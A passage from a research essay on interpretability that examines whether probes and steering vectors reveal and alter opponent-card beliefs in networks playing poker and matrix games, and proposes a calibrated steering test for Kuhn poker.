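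Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by what is inside the network rather than by accurate behaviour, since a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly. It calls a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input recovers it, which is also the reason for using a surface baseline. A board representation assembled from local rules can meet this standard.

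The same distinction applies to poker. A network might estimate a range from crude rules about bet sizes and then rely on that estimate for every decision. Edits would show that the network used the estimate, and a comparison with the exact posterior would show that the estimate was rough.

### Why a posterior is harder to edit than a board

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that in Othello, the moves and the rules together determine the board. An edited board therefore has a definite list of legal moves, and researchers can score the network by counting its mistakes. In poker, changing an opponent's likely cards affects how profitable actions are but not which ones are legal, so the experimenter needs to know how the network's choices should vary with its belief.

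The size of the edit also matters more with hidden cards. A disc is either black or white, so pushing the activations somewhat too far towards "white" still leaves it white. Pushing them too far for a card turns a reasonable suspicion into near certainty, which may change the correct play.

An edited belief can also contradict the rest of the hand. Activations at earlier tokens still encode the bets, and later layers can use them to restore the original estimate. The same conflict arises in Othello networks, where repeated edits overcame it. In poker, an edit could assign the opponent a card that the player is holding, which would not have happened in any training hand.

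### Steering language models in strategic games

Of the poker studies discussed here, only the one by Sobotka and colleagues includes a steering experiment on an opponent's card. Without changing the prompt, they used their probes' weights as steering vectors to push the models towards different opponent strategies in the matrix games, higher opposing cards in three-player Kuhn poker, and different secret words in The Chameleon. They tried multiplying the vectors by 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and chose the multiplier that worked best on 50 separate trials.

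For comparison, they ran games in which the hidden fact really was different. In poker, the opponent held a stronger card and played accordingly. A trial counted as a success if steering moved the model's probabilities for its next action closer, in total variation distance, to those in the comparison game. They took 50 per cent as the chance level.

In the matrix games, about 70 per cent of 300 trials moved towards the target, compared with about 50 per cent of 200 trials for gpt-oss 20B in poker. Steering towards secret words also stayed near chance, which Sobotka and colleagues attribute to using the models' own word vectors instead of a trained probe. They conclude that the decoded beliefs influence actions, but weakly.

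The 70 per cent is too high to be luck if chance is 50 per cent, but chance may be higher. Llama often gives the action labelled A a probability above 0.9. Any disturbance that makes its probabilities more even will bring them closer to every target with a more even split, whatever the vector represents. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how often this happens, but Sobotka and colleagues report no such control. Their score also counts a tiny movement towards the target as a full success.

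The null result in poker is uncertain for two other reasons. With 200 trials, an observed rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 56 per cent. Matching the model's choices in the comparison games is also a demanding test, because an opponent with a stronger card may bet differently. The model then receives a different history and perhaps a different pot, so even a perfect change of belief in the original game might not reproduce the choice it makes in the comparison game.

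Sobotka and colleagues may also have steered at the wrong layer. They used the layer where the probe had worked best, which isn't necessarily a good layer for changing the estimate. For the opponent's strategy in Llama, that was layer 10 of 80, which leaves many later layers that could restore the original estimate from the history. For the opponent's card in Qwen3, it was layer 60 of 64, which leaves very few layers to turn an edited belief into a decision.

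### What the model could have earned

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how much better the models could have played with the information that the probe decoded. This test involves no editing. In 1,000 matrix games with random payoffs, they took the decoded probabilities b of the opponent's actions and computed the best response, the action a with the highest expected payoff:

Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

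The sum runs over the opponent's actions a′, and u(a, a′) is the player's payoff. Across the three models, this best response earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2 per cent of the improvement over random choice that was possible for a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4 per cent of that improvement.

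Most of the gain doesn't require a belief about the opponent, so these figures are weaker evidence of an accurate but unused belief than they seem. In the game printed in the paper, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and action A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With independent random payoffs, half of all games have an action that is better in this way.

A player could ignore the history and assume that the opponent picks A or B with equal probability. If opponents' strategies are uniformly distributed, as they were in the probing experiment, the averages can be calculated exactly.

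| Player | Distance covered from random choice to the ideal | Games in which it picks the better action |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own play | 34% | not reported |
| best response to an even split | 87% | 86% |
| best response to the decoded belief | about 98% | about 95% |

The 95 per cent in the last cell is the share of games in which the best response earned more than the models' play. The two shares measure nearly the same thing, because a model that gives the worse action even a small probability earns less than a player who always picks the better one.

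The player who assumes an even split would get about 79 per cent of the improvement available over Llama's play, so the test mainly shows that Llama makes poor use of the payoffs in its prompt. Using the decoded belief adds a smaller but real improvement.

That improvement may not come from an inference in the model either. The probe here decodes the opponent's strategy, the target that the surface baseline predicted nearly as well as the probe did. A linear map from the recorded actions would support nearly the same best responses.

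Other results do suggest that models have trouble acting on beliefs. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. A badly aimed steering vector can't explain this, because the prompt made the belief available to the model. Stronger models may have less trouble. Playing the best response to its own stated beliefs raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoffs in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three.

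### An unused belief or the wrong direction

Weak steering has two possible explanations. The model may hold an accurate belief but make little use of it, or its decisions may depend on a richer representation, spread over many directions, that the probe only partly captures.

Sobotka and colleagues discuss both and reply that the two are largely the same for their purposes. An accurate estimate is present when the model chooses its action, in a linear form that the next components could read. If the representation that governs the action doesn't use this estimate, the model is failing to use available information, whatever the reason. They see incomplete routing of the estimate to the decision as one possible cause of this failure. They add that the payoff test doesn't depend on finding the right direction, since it doesn't change the activations.

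The reply works as a defence of the claim that the models could perform better with information they contain. It doesn't settle whether the probe found a belief the model had formed, because a linear combination of stored actions would also predict the hidden cards accurately, be easy for a probe to read and be poorly used by the model.

In the three-hop games, where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama still chose the best response 94 per cent of the time and Qwen3 86 per cent. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without first representing the opponent's type.

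### How edits mislead

An edit can change behaviour simply by breaking the network. Karvonen found that an oversized skill vector produced illegal moves and random characters. Even a smaller edit that deleted one pawn from the chess network's activations made the positions of the other pawns less distinct, and the edited network still made illegal moves 8 per cent of the time.

Probe weights are a particular risk because the best vector for reading a quantity is usually not the one along which the network writes it. Suppose a network writes its belief b along (1, 0) and the size of the last bet s along (1, 1), so its activations are (b + s, s). The probe has to subtract the second entry from the first to recover b, which gives it the weights (1, −1). But

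(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

so adding the probe's weights to the activations raises the belief by 2 and lowers the apparent bet by 1. A smaller bet is cheaper to call. The network might call more often for that reason alone.

A vector can also act through a part of the network that is normally dormant. Suppose one entry of the activations holds the log-odds of a jack, but no later layer reads it. Another entry is zero in every ordinary hand, but a positive value there would make the network call more often. The second entry never varies in the probe's training data, so the data don't determine what weight the probe should give it. If the steering vector increases both entries, adding it raises the decoded probability of a jack and makes the network call. The researcher would expect this result if the network used its estimate of the jack, but the network never does. *Is This the Subspace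 You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this illusion for edits that replace part of one input's activations with another's. The risk is greater when researchers choose a vector because it changes the output.

Erasure has a similar problem with correlated features. In poker, the direction that best predicts a strong opposing hand will often overlap with the one that encodes a large bet. Removing the first direction may also remove information about how much a call costs, which would make the network play worse even if it never had a belief about the cards. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* argues that removal methods can fail to remove the intended concept and can also destroy features that the task needs.

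When an edit has no effect, the network may have restored the estimate from earlier tokens or reached the same decision by another route. Nanda and colleagues found that late in Othello games, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board representation in 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. They suggest that several circuits operate at once. Erasing the board representation in such positions might do little harm, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

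### A steering test for poker

Small poker games allow a much sharper test, because a researcher can calculate how much each edit should change the network's output. The network should learn by playing for chips against opponents who bluff at different rates, and it should see earlier hands by the same opponent. The correct belief about the opponent's card then varies even when the network's own card and the current bet stay the same.

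1. Compute the exact posterior for many unedited hands in which the network holds the queen and faces a bet. Record how often the network calls at each probability of a jack.
2. Build a steering vector from pairs of hands with the same cards and current bet, but different posteriors because of what the opponent did earlier. This keeps the size of the current bet out of the vector.
3. Add the vector at several doses, including negative ones, and at several layers. Set the doses by the change in log-odds that a probe reports on separate hands.
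4. Predict the calling frequency at each dose from the curve recorded in step 1.
5. Repeat the edits with at least a hundred random vectors of equal length. Include some drawn to match the spread of real activations, since a network may hardly react to directions in which its activations never vary.

Suppose the network calls with probability 1 / (1 + e^−g) on unedited hands, where g is the average gain, in chips, from calling. The predictions below start from a 1/4 chance of a jack.

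| Change in log-odds of a jack | Probability of a jack | Average gain from calling | Predicted calling frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 35% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| +0.55 | 0.37 | +0.46 | 61% |
| +1.10 | 0.50 | +1.00 | 73% |
| +2.20 | 0.75 | +2.00 | 88% |

The curve comes from the network's own play, so the test doesn't assume that the network plays well. Random vectors might push calling towards 50 per cent or break the network at high doses, but they should not lower the calling frequency at the negative dose and raise it by the right amounts at the positive ones. When the network holds the king or the jack, no dose should change its calling frequency, because the opponent's card doesn't affect the value of a call. If steering makes it fold kings, the vector is doing something other than changing its belief.

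In a plot of observed changes against predicted ones, a slope near 1 would mean that the edit affects the network much as real evidence does. A slope near 0 could mean either that the network doesn't use the belief or that the vector is wrong. Erasing the direction can help distinguish these. If the network then stops adjusting its calls based on an opponent's bluffing record, but still responds normally to its own card and the size of the bet, the direction carried information needed for that adjustment.

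The steering vector might still encode only that the opponent has bluffed before. A second network, trained on records of the same kind of game, can be used to distinguish this from a belief about the card. In the earlier example with two types of Kuhn player, a known bluff makes a jack more likely after a bet but less likely after a check. A vector for "this player has bluffed" should therefore raise the predicted chance of a jack at showdown after a bet and lower it after a check, whereas a vector for "the first player holds a jack" should raise it in both cases.
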